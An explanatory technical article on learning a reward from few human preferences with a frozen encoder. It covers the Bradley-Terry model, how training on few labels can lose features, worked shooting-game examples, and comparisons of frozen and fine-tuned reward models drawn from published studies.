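# Learning a reward from few preferences with a frozen encoder: overfitting and how to detect it

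## How a reward is learned from preferences when the encoder is frozen

Reward learning from preferences gives a computer system a goal by asking people which of two behaviours they like better, over many pairs, and searching for a reward that agrees with their choices. A reward is a number attached to a situation, high for good situations and low for bad ones. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward. The reward is easy to write down for some tasks, such as a video game with a score, but for others nobody knows how to write it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. It is hard to write a formula for a well-scrambled egg, but most people can watch two short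 clips and pick the better one.

A policy is the rule the system uses to choose an action in each situation. Running a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of situations and actions. A trajectory's return is the sum of the rewards along it. A preference is a label that records which of two trajectories a person judged better. These labels reflect the true reward, the person's actual objective, which the learner never observes directly. For a language model, a trajectory is usually one answer to one prompt, and the person picks between two answers.

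Labels take people time to provide, so there are rarely many of them. In the 2017 experiments, each clip lasted one or two seconds, a contractor needed three to five seconds to give a label, and a single task took several hundred to several thousand labels.

### From choices to numbers

Fitting a reward to such labels requires an assumption about how rewards turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Zermelo published it in 1928 for chess, and Bradley and Terry, whose names stuck, rediscovered it independently in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. Each competitor i has a positive strength π_i, and i beats j with probability π_i / (π_i + π_j). For trajectories the strength is the exponential of the return, so the probability that a person prefers B to A is

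P(B preferred to A) = exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

where R(A) and R(B) are the two returns. Dividing top and bottom by exp(R(B)) turns this into 1 / (1 + exp(R(A) − R(B))), so only the difference between the returns matters. A difference of 0 means a coin toss, a difference of 1 means 73%, and a difference of 3 means 95%. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way. Fitting the reward then means searching for the one under which the labels people actually gave are as probable as possible.

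Raters also make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however large the gap in return. Other versions of the model multiply every return by a constant, β, that reflects how reliable the labels are assumed to be.

### A linear reward on frozen features

A reward network has two parts. The encoder, written φ, turns a situation (one screen of an Atari game, say) into a list of k numbers, the features. The last layer holds k weights, written w, and combines the features into a single reward:

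R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

Freezing the encoder means holding φ fixed and fitting only w to the preferences. The return of a trajectory τ then simplifies, because w is the same at every step and comes out of the sum:

R(τ) = Σ w·φ(s) = w·Σ φ(s) = w·Φ(τ)

The summed features Φ(τ) do not depend on w, so the encoder needs to run only once on each recorded trajectory if the sum is stored. Trying a new w then takes k multiplications per trajectory.

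Freezing the encoder saves a lot of computation. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) used 64 features and, for each of five Atari games, twelve recorded plays, which make 66 pairs. Their method, Bayesian REX, could draw 100,000 candidate weight vectors in about five minutes on a laptop. An older approach, which has to train a game-playing agent to assess each candidate, needed more than ten hours for one. Policies can be evaluated in the same way, because a policy's average summed features only need to be measured once and can then be multiplied by any weight vector w to give its expected return under that reward.

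Language-model work uses the same design. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) argues for training reward models on stored encoder outputs because the experiments need less compute and are easier to repeat. Training and evaluating an ordinary reward model built on the small GPT-2 took over two hours on a CPU. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) freezes the features and fits a separate w for each user. With φ fixed, fitting w is logistic regression, which is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. As few as 30 comparisons were enough to adapt the reward to a new user.

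This approach assumes that some w makes w·φ close to the true reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) states this assumption and checks it by regressing known rewards on the frozen features over 10,000 recorded steps. In one test domain, Pointmass, the error was negligible. However, the check requires the true reward, which someone learning from preferences does not have.

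### The problem with training the encoder on the same preferences

One way to get the features is to train the whole network on the ranked plays, then freeze everything except the last layer. Brown and Niekum (2019) described this option for an early version of Bayesian REX in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*. In the 2020 paper, Brown and colleagues mention the same method but warn that an encoder that learns from a small number of preferences may overfit to them and "fail to capture features relevant to the ground-truth reward function". They therefore trained the encoder on several other prediction tasks as well.

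They had no way to tell whether that was enough. Their guarantees about a policy's performance hold only if the features are good, and they leave detecting missing relevant features to future work.

### Three plays of a shooting game

The difficulty appears in a made-up shooting game where the encoder outputs two numbers for each second of play, the hits landed in that second and a 1 for surviving it. A play's features are the sums of these numbers, which are its total hits and total seconds. Three recorded plays have features A (2, 20), B (5, 50) and C (9, 90). A person who cares only about hits ranks A below B and B below C. In a fourth play, not yet labeled, the player hides in a corner for 100 seconds and never fires, so its features are (0, 100).

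| Play | Hits | Seconds | Return, weight on hits only: w = (1, 0) | Return, weight on time only: w = (0, 0.1) | Blend: hits + time/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 50 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| C | 9 | 90 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Idle | 0 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The three labelled plays have returns of 2, 5 and 9 whether all the weight is on hits or all of it is on time, at a tenth of a point per second. The Bradley-Terry probabilities are therefore also identical: 95% for B over A, 98% for C over B and 99.9% for C over A. Good players live longer, so hits and time rise in proportion in these recordings. A pair of weights (a, b) fits all three labels exactly when a + 10b > 0. The two rewards differ on the idle play, which ranks below A when the weight is on hits and above C when the weight is on time.

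Brown and colleagues met a real version of this in the Atari game Beam Rider. They suspected that the learned reward paid a little for every time step, and tested it with a policy that does nothing at all. The policy survived for 99,994 steps, until the emulator timed out, and scored 0 points. Its average predicted return was 102.5. The best of four partly trained agents, with a game score of about 2,587, had a predicted return of only 57.6. (Between clips of equal length, a constant payment per step cancels out. Between whole plays it does not.)

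A builder whose reward favours the idle play could be facing any of three faults, and they call for different repairs.

The mildest failure is a wrongly weighted feature. The encoder outputs both hits and seconds, and the fitting procedure happened to put the weight on seconds. One more label can fix this. If the person ranks the idle play below A, the weights must satisfy 100b < 2a + 20b, so a > 40b, and a reward based on time alone no longer fits. The choice of plays matters more here than the number of labels, because a thousand more plays with ten seconds to every hit would add nothing. Beam Rider looks like a case of this kind, because some other weightings that fitted the same labels gave the do-nothing policy a hugely negative return, so the features did distinguish it from real play.

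*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method for choosing which comparisons to ask a person to make. A robot arm carrying a cup or a utensil starts from the person's demonstrations. The software identifies features whose weights the demonstrations left uncertain, such as the distance to a bystander, and asks the person to compare movements that differ in those features. In simulation, this beat a standard way of choosing questions by up to 30.8% when few questions were asked. The method needs a list of candidate features and can only correct the weights of features on that list.

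Now suppose we train the encoder itself on the three labels and then freeze it. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes each weight in proportion to how much its input differs between the two plays in a pair. With time counted in units of ten seconds, the differences in hits and time are 3 and 3, 4 and 4, and 7 and 7 for the three pairs, so the weights on both inputs change by the same amount every time. The encoder can easily end up with a single feature, hits + time/10. This feature scores A, B and C at 4, 10 and 18, which fits the labels perfectly, but it scores the idle play at 10, the same as B. The last layer then has only one weight to set. A positive weight ranks the idle play above A, while a negative weight ranks it below A but reverses the order of A, B and C. Hits are now a lost feature, meaning that the true reward depends on them but they can't be recovered from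 the encoder's output.

A more complex last layer cannot recover distinctions that the encoder discards. If the encoder maps two inputs to the same point, any function on top must give them the same reward, so the model has to predict 50% for the choice between them. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) call the resulting error the embedding loss and show that it depends on the encoder alone. Keeping every distinction has a drawback when the labels come from many people, because finer features can expose disagreements that no single reward satisfies. This problem does not arise with one consistent rater, as in the shooting game.

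More labels don't help either while the blend stays frozen. If we add the label that puts the idle play below A, the best-fitting weight is about 0.17, and the idle play still has a 73% chance of beating A. If we enter that label five times, the best weight turns negative, so C, the best play of all, comes last.

Barreto and colleagues found what looks like the same fault in language models. They simulated users with differing tastes and tried to predict the choices of 500 new users from ten comparisons each. When the encoder had learned from labels that identified the rater, fitting new last-layer weights predicted about 70% of choices correctly. Refitting the last layer did no better than leaving the model unchanged when the encoder had learned from labels that pooled the raters. They take this as a sign that features learned without telling users apart do not capture how users differ.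 That is probably right, but the second model's last layer also had far more weights to fit than the 32 in the first, so ten comparisons may have been too few for it.

The remaining possibility is that the encoder never recorded hits, perhaps because it was trained on a task in which they did not matter or because its input shows only the clock. Its one feature is then seconds survived. The idle play scores higher than even C, and a 90-second play with no hits scores the same as C, though the blend would at least have ranked those last two correctly.

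Robots with hand-written features can have this fault. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who keeps pushing a robot's arm down because cups should stay close to the table, when the robot has no feature for height above the table. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) proposes that the person teach the missing feature separately before the robot refits the reward. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021), a small network adds one feature, learned from each user's comparisons of simulated driving, to four hand-written ones. Accuracy on fresh comparisons rose by between 2% and 21% for fourteen of the fifteen users. The exception was the user whose choices the four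 original features already predicted best.

While the encoder stays frozen, more labels can correct a wrongly weighted feature, but they can't supply a feature that was lost or never recorded. Recovering a lost feature requires retraining the encoder on labels that include something like the idle play. Retraining also works for a never-recorded feature if the raw input shows it. Otherwise, someone has to add the feature by hand.

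Extra labels can still reveal these faults, since no weight will fit them all, but the poor fit is easy to misread. Bobu and colleagues point out that methods that track uncertainty over the weights consider which weighting is correct, but not whether any of them is. A missing feature can look like slight noise in the person's answers. With the blended encoder, for example, a weight of 0.17 gives B only a 73% chance of beating A, which a builder would also expect from a careless rater.

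## Choosing or training the encoder

The encoder has to capture the features the reward depends on before it is frozen, because the last layer can't recover a feature the encoder has lost. Training the encoder on a few preferences can make it lose features, as happened in the shooting game. The gradient of the loss shows how this happens.

### What one label changes in the encoder

Suppose a person prefers play B to play A. Let d = w·Φ(B) − w·Φ(A) be the difference in predicted return, and let p be the Bradley-Terry probability of the person's choice. The loss for this label is −log p. Its gradients are

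- for the last-layer weights w: −(1 − p)(Φ(B) − Φ(A))
- for the preferred play's features Φ(B): −(1 − p) w
- for the other play's features Φ(A): (1 − p) w

The gradients for A's and B's features are both multiples of w, so gradient descent shifts B's features along w and A's features the opposite way. With 64 features, the label provides no gradient in the 63 directions orthogonal to w, even if the true reward depends on them.

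The gradient also shrinks as the fit improves, because the factor 1 − p falls from 0.5 when the two returns are equal to 0.007 when they differ by 5. If one property of the plays is enough to fit every label, training nearly stops before the encoder learns any others. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates this by training a network with 500 hidden units to sort points in a plane into two classes. In one arrangement, no straight line separates the classes, and the network learns a boundary that depends on both coordinates. When the points are shifted slightly so that the horizontal coordinate is enough to separate the classes, the network learns to use only that coordinate. With few labels, there are fewer plays to rank, so a single property is more likely to rank them all correctly.

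In the shooting game, suppose the encoder has two features, each a weighted sum of hits and time, with time in units of ten seconds. One feature starts with weights of 0.5 on hits and 0.1 on time, the other with 0.2 and 0.6. As before, each update on the three labels changes a feature's two weights by the same amount, so the gaps between them stay at 0.4 and −0.4. These gaps come from the random initialisation, but a last layer fitted later could still use them to tell hits from time.

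Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each update to discourage overfitting, removes the gaps between each feature's two weights. Training on the labels keeps restoring the part that the two weights have in common, but nothing restores the gaps, so both features end up as copies of hits + time/10.

How quickly this happens depends on the optimiser. Brown and colleagues trained their Atari encoders using Adam, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.001, for 60,000 updates in most games. Adam divides each weight's gradient by the recent typical size of that gradient, and in the usual implementation the decay is part of the gradient. A weight that gets no gradient from any label can therefore shrink by about 0.001 per update and be close to zero after a few hundred updates. Under plain gradient descent, the same weight would lose only about 6% of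 its size over the whole run.

### What the derivation leaves open

A real network may not lose features. The derivation treats each play's features as if training could move them separately, but an encoder's weights are shared across all inputs. An update that moves B's features along w also changes the features of every other play, often in directions other than w, which can strengthen a useful feature as easily as weaken one. The vector w also changes during training, so later labels push features along a somewhat different line from earlier ones. If the labelled pairs differ in what the person cares about, the direction that separates them is the one the builder wants.

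Theory offers little help here. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* that most mathematical work on reward learning assumes the features are fixed and known. They study a network that has to find its own features. In their setting, the true reward depends on a single hidden direction in the input, the inputs are random Gaussian vectors, and each training example gives a noisy reading of the reward instead of a comparison. They prove that a constant fraction of the network's neurons align with the hidden direction. Training on rewards can therefore find the relevant feature, but their guarantee needs a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to the length of the input vector. Brown and colleagues had 66 comparisons in their Atari experiments, where each input has 28,224 numbers (four frames of 84 by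 84 pixels).

Language-model experiments come closer to a direct test. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) examined how strongly individual pairs of answers change a reward model during training. Among pairs on which the model was equally wrong, those whose answers had more distant features produced larger updates. For the last layer, this follows from the formula above, where the gradient for w contains Φ(B) − Φ(A). Two pieces of code that differ by one logical error have nearly the same features, so the pair produces a weak update even when the model ranks the two in the wrong order. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the reasoning pairs had the closest features and the weakest updates.

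Xie and colleagues then weighted each pair by the inverse of its feature distance, which improved results on the reasoning category by more than 5%. That gain suggests that the weak updates had been hurting performance, at least in models trained on 80,000 pairs. This is a concern for a builder with few labels, because a distinction that the encoder barely represents also gets the least correction.

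A small result from robotics also fits the argument. Katz and colleagues trained an extra driving feature on 70 comparisons per person. When they tried learning more than one, the additional features were redundant and brought no significant improvement. This would happen if the labels push along a single direction, but also if one flexible feature is enough for the driving task.

### Adding prediction tasks

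If the preference labels train the encoder's features along too few directions, other training tasks can train them along more. Brown and colleagues added such tasks, using the same twelve plays per game that supplied the preferences. The plays came from partly trained agents and were ranked by true game score, so the labels contained no human error. They hid the score and the number of lives in the images. A network with four convolutional layers and two fully connected layers turned four consecutive frames into 64 features.

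They trained this encoder on the ranking and on four further tasks, none of which needs a label from a person:

- **Inverse dynamics.** Given the features of two consecutive moments, predict the action the player took between them. This keeps whatever the player controls, such as the position of the ship.
- **Forward dynamics.** Given the features of one moment and the action, predict the features of the next, repeated over five steps. This keeps short-term changes in the surroundings.
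- **Temporal distance.** Given two moments from the same play, predict how many steps lie between them. This keeps long-term progress through the game.
- **Autoencoder.** Reconstruct the frames from the features. This is meant to keep a little of everything on the screen.

For all of these except the autoencoder, a single layer makes the prediction from the features. A deeper predictor could extract information that the features encode nonlinearly. A single layer forces the encoder to represent that information so that a weighted sum of the features can recover it, and a weighted sum is all the reward's last layer can compute.

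Plots of the trained features were somewhat encouraging. In the racing game Enduro, which gives a point for each car the player passes and deducts one for each car that passes the player, certain features rose when the player overtook a car and others fell when a car overtook the player. In Breakout, breaking a brick often produced a small spike. But many of the Breakout features also drifted steadily as the game went on, tracking elapsed time. The temporal-distance task encourages such features, and the learned reward in Beam Rider had mistakenly relied on elapsed time. A training task that preserves a useful feature can therefore also make a misleading substitute easier to read from the encoder's output.

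In the ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, Brown and colleagues compared three ways of training the encoder. For each one, they fitted the last layer to the same preferences, trained a policy on the resulting reward and recorded the policy's true game score, averaged over 30 plays.

| Game | Best of the twelve plays | Ranking alone | Added tasks alone | Ranking plus added tasks |
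|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 4,276 | 180 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 32 | 410 | 367 | 393 |
| Enduro | 84 | 479 | 0 | 488 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 675 | 683 | 735 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,482 | 396 | 1,119 |

Adding tasks to ranking clearly helped in two of the five games, Beam Rider and Seaquest, and clearly hurt in Space Invaders, where it scored 1,119 against 1,482 for ranking alone. The other two games showed no clear difference. In Enduro, the added tasks led by only 8 points, while scores varied from play to play with a standard deviation of 89. In Breakout, ranking alone led by a similarly small margin.

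Each score in the table is the better of two, because Brown and colleagues tried two rewards per encoder. The "mean" reward averages over the posterior, which is the distribution over last-layer weights given the preferences and a prior. The "MAP" reward uses the single most probable weights found. For the combined encoder, the same ten scores appear in the paper's main results table and its ablation table, but with these two column labels swapped. The main table is probably correct. It gives the mean reward 488 points in Enduro and the MAP reward 135, and a separate evaluation of the two Enduro policies lists 497 and 134 in the same order, although the sentence describing that evaluation reverses them. If the main table is right, the added tasks helped in three or four games with the mean reward but in only one or two with the MAP reward, depending on whether the other columns of the ablation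 are swapped too.

The evidence for the overfitting worry is therefore mixed. The encoder trained on ranking alone produced policies that beat the best of the twelve plays in every game, which would be hard if it had lost most of the information that mattered. But an earlier version of the method, trained without the full set of added tasks, gives the worry some support. Its Beam Rider policy survived for a very long time by pressing left and right repeatedly to keep its ship between the enemies' lines of fire. Beam Rider is also the game where the added tasks helped most.

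The ablation shows the effect of leaving out the ranking much more clearly. With the added tasks alone, the policy scored 180 in Beam Rider, less than a seventh of the best recorded play, and 0 in Enduro. Prediction tasks preserve what is visible or predictable, and 64 features can't hold all of it. We can't tell from the scores whether the relevant features were missing or were present but too hard for the last layer to find with 66 comparisons.

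Another limit of adding prediction tasks is that they can't teach the encoder about situations the recordings don't contain. The best Breakout play scored 32 points, so the encoder was trained on almost no play in which the ball reaches the top rows of bricks. Brown and colleagues suggest adding exploratory plays to the pretraining data as future work. These plays need no ranking, so adding an idle or reckless one takes only the time to record it.

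### Borrowing features from other people and other models

An encoder can also be trained on labels from other people, and the gradient argument gives a reason to expect this to work. If each rater h has a separate weight vector w_h, each label pushes the features along the weights of the person who gave it. Labels from raters who care about different things then push the features in different directions, instead of all along a single pooled w.

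Barreto and colleagues train their reward-feature models by fitting one shared encoder together with a weight vector for each rater, using labels that carry an anonymous rater ID. In the main experiment, they started from Gemma 1.1 2B, a small open language model, and trained it on about 61,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, with choices made by simulated raters. Each rater either liked or disliked each of thirteen measurable properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs, which makes 8,192 possible raters. They did not give the network these properties, so it had to learn its own features.

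The roughly 70% accuracy from ten comparisons comes from this set-up. The researchers also used the adapted rewards to choose among up to 40 candidate answers, written by language models that had not produced the training data. New users preferred these choices to those made with a pooled reward, and the advantage grew with the number of candidates.

Their analysis also shows that, for a fixed number of labels, the error bound is lowest when every label comes from a newly drawn rater. Extra labels from a fixed set of raters lower the bound only to a floor, because those raters may not represent everyone else. With more raters, the bound keeps falling in proportion to one over the square root of their number.

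The approach assumes that the new person's reward is a weighted sum of criteria on which the earlier raters differed. The simulated users were built to fit this assumption, so the 70% is a favourable case. In a harder test, Barreto and colleagues used eight or ten existing reward models as raters, held one out at a time and adapted to it with 50 comparisons. The method matched or beat a pooled reward in most cases, but the researchers had removed examples with little disagreement from the data. Neither result shows that the method works for a person who cares about something that no earlier rater cared about.

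People also reveal what matters to them without giving any labels. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) asked 25 people to design signals for a small wheeled robot that finds lost objects. The participants chose sounds, head movements and videos for the robot's screen from a library of several thousand, and could try any of them on the robot. On average, each person tried 73 behaviours and spent about nine seconds on each, compared with 27 seconds to answer an explicit question about preferences. The method, CLEA, divides behaviours into those a person tried and those they passed over. It trains the encoder so that two behaviours from the same group have closer features than two from different groups.

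Dennler and colleagues tested the features on 42 new people, each of whom ranked ten sets of five behaviours. They fitted linear rewards with 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 features for each of the three kinds of signal. Encoders trained with CLEA recovered the person's preferences best in 13 of these 15 comparisons, but that count pools three variants. CLEA combined with a variational autoencoder won ten, CLEA with an ordinary autoencoder won two and CLEA alone won one. They scored the estimated weights by their agreement with the person's true weights, where 1 is perfect, and the highest score in any comparison was 0.44. As a stand-in for the true weights, they used the features of the behaviour that the person ranked first.

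Two findings from this study bear on the Atari results. For head movements, an encoder with random weights tied for the best accuracy when the reward on top was a small neural network. The random encoder had kept enough of the input to be useful, like the leftover gaps in the shooting game. Training the encoder to reconstruct its input, which is supposed to preserve everything, sometimes made the features worse. A fearful gesture and an excited one have similar joint angles, so an autoencoder gives them similar features, even though people interpret them very differently.

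CLEA assumes that a new person cares about the same qualities that made earlier people stop and try a behaviour. It also assumes that every available behaviour does the job safely, so only personal preference is left to learn. These assumptions suit a robot's beeps and head movements much better than they would suit a robot arm carrying hot coffee, because people browsing the arm's movements would have no reason to try the dangerous ones.

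When the behaviours are texts, a language model can propose the features in words. In *FaST*, Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025) give GPT-4o a questionnaire of fewer than a hundred questions, each with several possible answers, without showing it which answers anyone chose. They have it list 20 qualities on which the answers differ, such as how humorous an explanation is. A smaller frozen language model then scores every answer from 1 to 5 on each quality. The feature is the average of the five possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each, so an answer on the border between 3 and 4 gets a value in between. This leaves only 20 weights to fit for each user, one per quality.

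They tested this on fantasy characters choosing between three actions and on users choosing between four explanations of everyday questions. With 64 choices per character, the reward picked the right action 69.4% of the time in new situations, and with 50 choices per user, it picked the right explanation 75.3% of the time. Guessing would give 33% and 25%, and a fully fine-tuned reward model reached 63.9% and 72.0%. These results used Phi-4-Mini as the scoring model. With Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy fell to 63.9% and 71.0%.

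This method assumes that a person's objective is a weighted sum of qualities that a language model can name from the answers alone. In these experiments, GPT-4o both proposed the features and played the users who made the choices. The users who chose between explanations differed only in expertise, preferred level of detail and preferred tone, all of which are easy to put into words. Real people may choose for reasons that neither they nor the language model could easily name. But unlike with the other encoders, a builder can read the list of 20 qualities, or show it to the user, and notice that something is missing.

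The remaining option is to use a language model's internal features unchanged. *Reusing Embeddings* does this with Gemma 2B, which represents each answer as 2,048 numbers. The reward was computed from these numbers by a small neural network or a set of decision trees, both somewhat more flexible than a linear last layer. A reference reward model labelled the pairs in place of human raters, and the experimenters varied the number of labelled pairs from 500 to 10,000 and the share of wrong labels from about 5% to about 45%.

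With few labels or very noisy ones, the stored features did as well as a fine-tuned language model or better. On a harmlessness dataset, they matched it throughout. On a helpfulness dataset, they fell behind a fine-tuned Gemma 2B, which gained more from clean and plentiful labels. A partly lost feature would produce this pattern, because even good labels can't make up for information missing from the reward's inputs. The small network on top could also have failed to use features that were there.

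These embeddings use no information about anyone's preferences. Using them assumes that whatever the person cares about was already useful for predicting text, and that a simple reward function can extract it from the embedding. This is plausible for tone, topic or politeness, but less so for a single wrong step in a long proof, given how close together the reasoning pairs were in Xie and colleagues' experiments.

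### Matching the source to the data

Someone with recordings of one task and one person's ranking of them has few options beyond the approach of Brown and colleagues. The ablation supports training the encoder on the ranking and the prediction tasks together, and gives a strong reason not to use the prediction tasks alone. Because adding the prediction tasks made results worse in Space Invaders, it is worth training a second encoder on the ranking alone and comparing the two rewards. Collecting more unlabelled recordings would probably help most, particularly recordings of behaviour where success and survival don't go together as they usually do. If the reward should not depend on elapsed time, the temporal-distance task is the first to leave out, though nobody has tested removing it alone.

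For text, the number of labels is a reasonable guide to choosing an encoder. With fewer than a hundred choices from one person, named qualities have the best evidence behind them, if the builder can check the list with that person. With 500 pairs or more, the builder can try stored embeddings in an afternoon. With thousands of clean labels, keeping the encoder frozen may reduce accuracy, and the case for updating some of its weights is stronger.

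A project that already collects labels from many people should store an anonymous rater ID with each label, because without the IDs the labels can't be used to train a reward-feature model later. Storing the IDs adds almost nothing to the cost of collecting labels. Logs of people browsing or trying out options before they settle on one can also be used to train an encoder, but only for the kinds of behaviour that people had reason to explore.

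An untrained encoder with random weights is a useful baseline, wherever the chosen encoder comes from. If a pretrained encoder does no better, its pretraining hasn't helped with this person's preferences. A builder can also check whether the frozen features capture a property the reward should depend on, by training a small model to predict that property from them.

A builder can combine features from several sources. Katz and colleagues mixed learned and hand-written features, and Barreto and colleagues suggest adding hand-written features for agreed standards such as safety or factual accuracy. Combining sets lowers the risk that a needed feature is missing from all of them, but it also gives the last layer more weights to fit from the same few labels.

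## Deciding how much of the network to freeze

A builder can freeze the encoder or train it on the preferences. A frozen encoder cannot adapt to the task, so more labels will not improve how it represents a distinction it captures badly. Full fine-tuning, which updates the encoder and the last layer together, removes this limit. But the labels cover only some situations, and fitting them can damage features that matter in others.

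### How fine-tuning distorts good features

The best-known account of this damage comes from image classification. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) started with encoders pretrained on large image collections. They trained either the whole network (fine-tuning) or only the last layer (keeping the encoder frozen) on a new dataset, then tested the result on similar images and on different ones. For example, a network trained on sketches had to classify photographs and paintings, and one trained on satellite images of North America had to classify images of Africa and Europe. Fine-tuning was more accurate on similar images, averaging 85.1% against 82.9% for the frozen encoder, but less accurate across ten tests with different images, averaging 59.3% against 66.2%.

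Their explanation, applied here to preferences, uses a network with a linear encoder and a linear last layer. A label changes a linear encoder only along the difference between the two inputs being compared. If no labelled pair differs in some property, the encoder's treatment of that property stays the same. The last layer usually starts from random weights or zeros, so it has to change a lot, and the features for properties that do differ between labelled inputs change along with it. The trained last layer suits those changed features, but it doesn't match the unchanged features for the untested property.

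Suppose the shooting game has both enemy and friendly ships, and the true reward is one point for each enemy hit and minus one for each friendly hit. The pretrained encoder has a single feature, a × enemy hits − b × friendly hits, with a = b = 1, so the feature equals the true reward. The last layer has one weight, w, which starts at 0. None of the labelled plays contains a friendly ship.

Training raises w × a, the reward for an enemy hit, because that makes the labels more probable. With a frozen encoder, only w can grow, and the penalty for a friendly hit, w × b, grows with it. In full fine-tuning, each update raises w in proportion to a, and a in proportion to w, so a² − w² stays at its starting value of 1 if the steps are small. No label involves b, so b stays at 1.

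| Training | w | a | Reward per enemy hit | Penalty per friendly hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.13 | 2.35 | 5 | 2.13 |
| Full fine-tuning, continued | 7.04 | 7.11 | 50 | 7.04 |

A play that hits one friendly ship for every enemy is worth nothing to the person, and the frozen reward scores it zero. The fine-tuned reward gives it 2.87 points for each such pair of hits, and this mismatch grows as training continues. More preferences from the same recordings would not reveal the mismatch, because both rewards rank the recorded plays correctly.

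In this example, stopping early would help, since the two kinds of hit start out in the right proportion. But with several features, a random last layer also combines them wrongly at first. Kumar and colleagues prove, for squared error on known outputs, that if the pretrained features are good enough, fine-tuning from a random last layer leaves some error on unfamiliar inputs at every point in training. In their tests with real networks, fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for the frozen encoder, even when they used the out-of-distribution images to pick the stopping point and learning rate for fine-tuning.

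The mismatch is less clear-cut in a real network, which uses the same weights for every input. On a dataset of animal pictures, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188. The features of unfamiliar images moved by 0.0167, about 89% as far, although in the linear theory they should hardly move. This difference is in the predicted direction but too small to show by itself that distortion explains the whole loss of accuracy.

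### What the argument for freezing assumes

For freezing to beat fine-tuning on unfamiliar inputs, the pretrained features have to be good enough that a single last layer can turn them into nearly correct answers for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Kumar and colleagues tested this condition by swapping in a weaker encoder. With the original encoder, freezing beat fine-tuning on unfamiliar animals by 82.2% to 77.8%. With the weaker one, fine-tuning beat freezing by 71% to 66%.

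The shift also has to be large for a frozen encoder to beat fine-tuning. On a test set collected to resemble the training images as closely as possible, fine-tuning scored 92.3% and the frozen encoder 82.7%.

The proof that freezing works better also assumes that the training examples vary in more independent directions than there are features, so that they determine every weight in the last layer. This assumption matters more when labels are few. In the shooting game, the encoder had already combined hits on enemies and hits on friendly ships into one feature, so labels about enemies also determined the penalty for hitting friendly ships. If the encoder had output two separate features, the reward trained on the frozen encoder would have kept its starting weight of zero on friendly hits. A builder with a hundred labels and 2,000 features has a similar problem, because freezing protects the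 features but doesn't determine how the last layer should weigh those that the labels don't test.

The 2026 study *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* gives some evidence of this from language models. It fitted a linear last layer to frozen features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, separately on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, and tested all four rewards on comparisons from one of those datasets. The size of the gap between the rewards the model gave the two answers in a pair did not fully explain its accuracy, which also depended on how well the training comparisons connected to the test comparisons.

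### Fitting the last layer first

As a compromise, Kumar and colleagues recommend fitting the last layer with the encoder frozen, then fine-tuning the whole network from there. Because the last layer already fits well when fine-tuning begins, the features barely change. On the animal pictures, they changed about a seventeenth as much as in ordinary fine-tuning. The procedure averaged 85.7% on similar images and 68.9% on different ones, beating both alternatives on both averages. It adds little training time, because fitting the last layer is quick. The supporting proof covers only perfect features, where the frozen encoder already makes no errors.

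With preferences, the second stage should be short. Suppose the last layer in the shooting game first reaches w = 5 on the frozen feature, and fine-tuning then continues until an enemy hit is worth 6 points. The penalty for a friendly hit is then 5.04, still fairly close to 6. If training continues until an enemy hit is worth 50 points, the penalty is only 7.96, hardly better than the 7.04 from ordinary fine-tuning. When the training data give the correct outputs as numbers, training settles once the predictions match them. With preferences, if some set of weights fits every comparison, making the rewards larger always improves the fit a little, so the drift continues until the builder stops training.

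### Frozen and fine-tuned reward models

In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) compared frozen and fine-tuned versions of a reward model built on Gemma 2B. They trained both on 8,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of judgments of chatbot answers. On other comparisons from the same collection, the frozen version scored 62.2% and the fine-tuned one 66.1%. On HHH-Alignment, which tests judgments of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the frozen version scored 68.8% and the fine-tuned one 65.1%. On MT-Bench, a set of human judgments of answers to other questions, the two were nearly equal, at 67.6% and 67.7%.

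Yang and colleagues take this as a sign of feature distortion, which is reasonable, but only one of the two out-of-distribution benchmarks supports it. That benchmark, HHH-Alignment, has only about 220 pairs, so a 3.7-point lead is roughly eight pairs. The comparison also differs a little from the one in the theory. The fine-tuned version used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, so it may have distorted the features less than full fine-tuning would. The frozen version had a small nonlinear network on top instead of a single linear layer.

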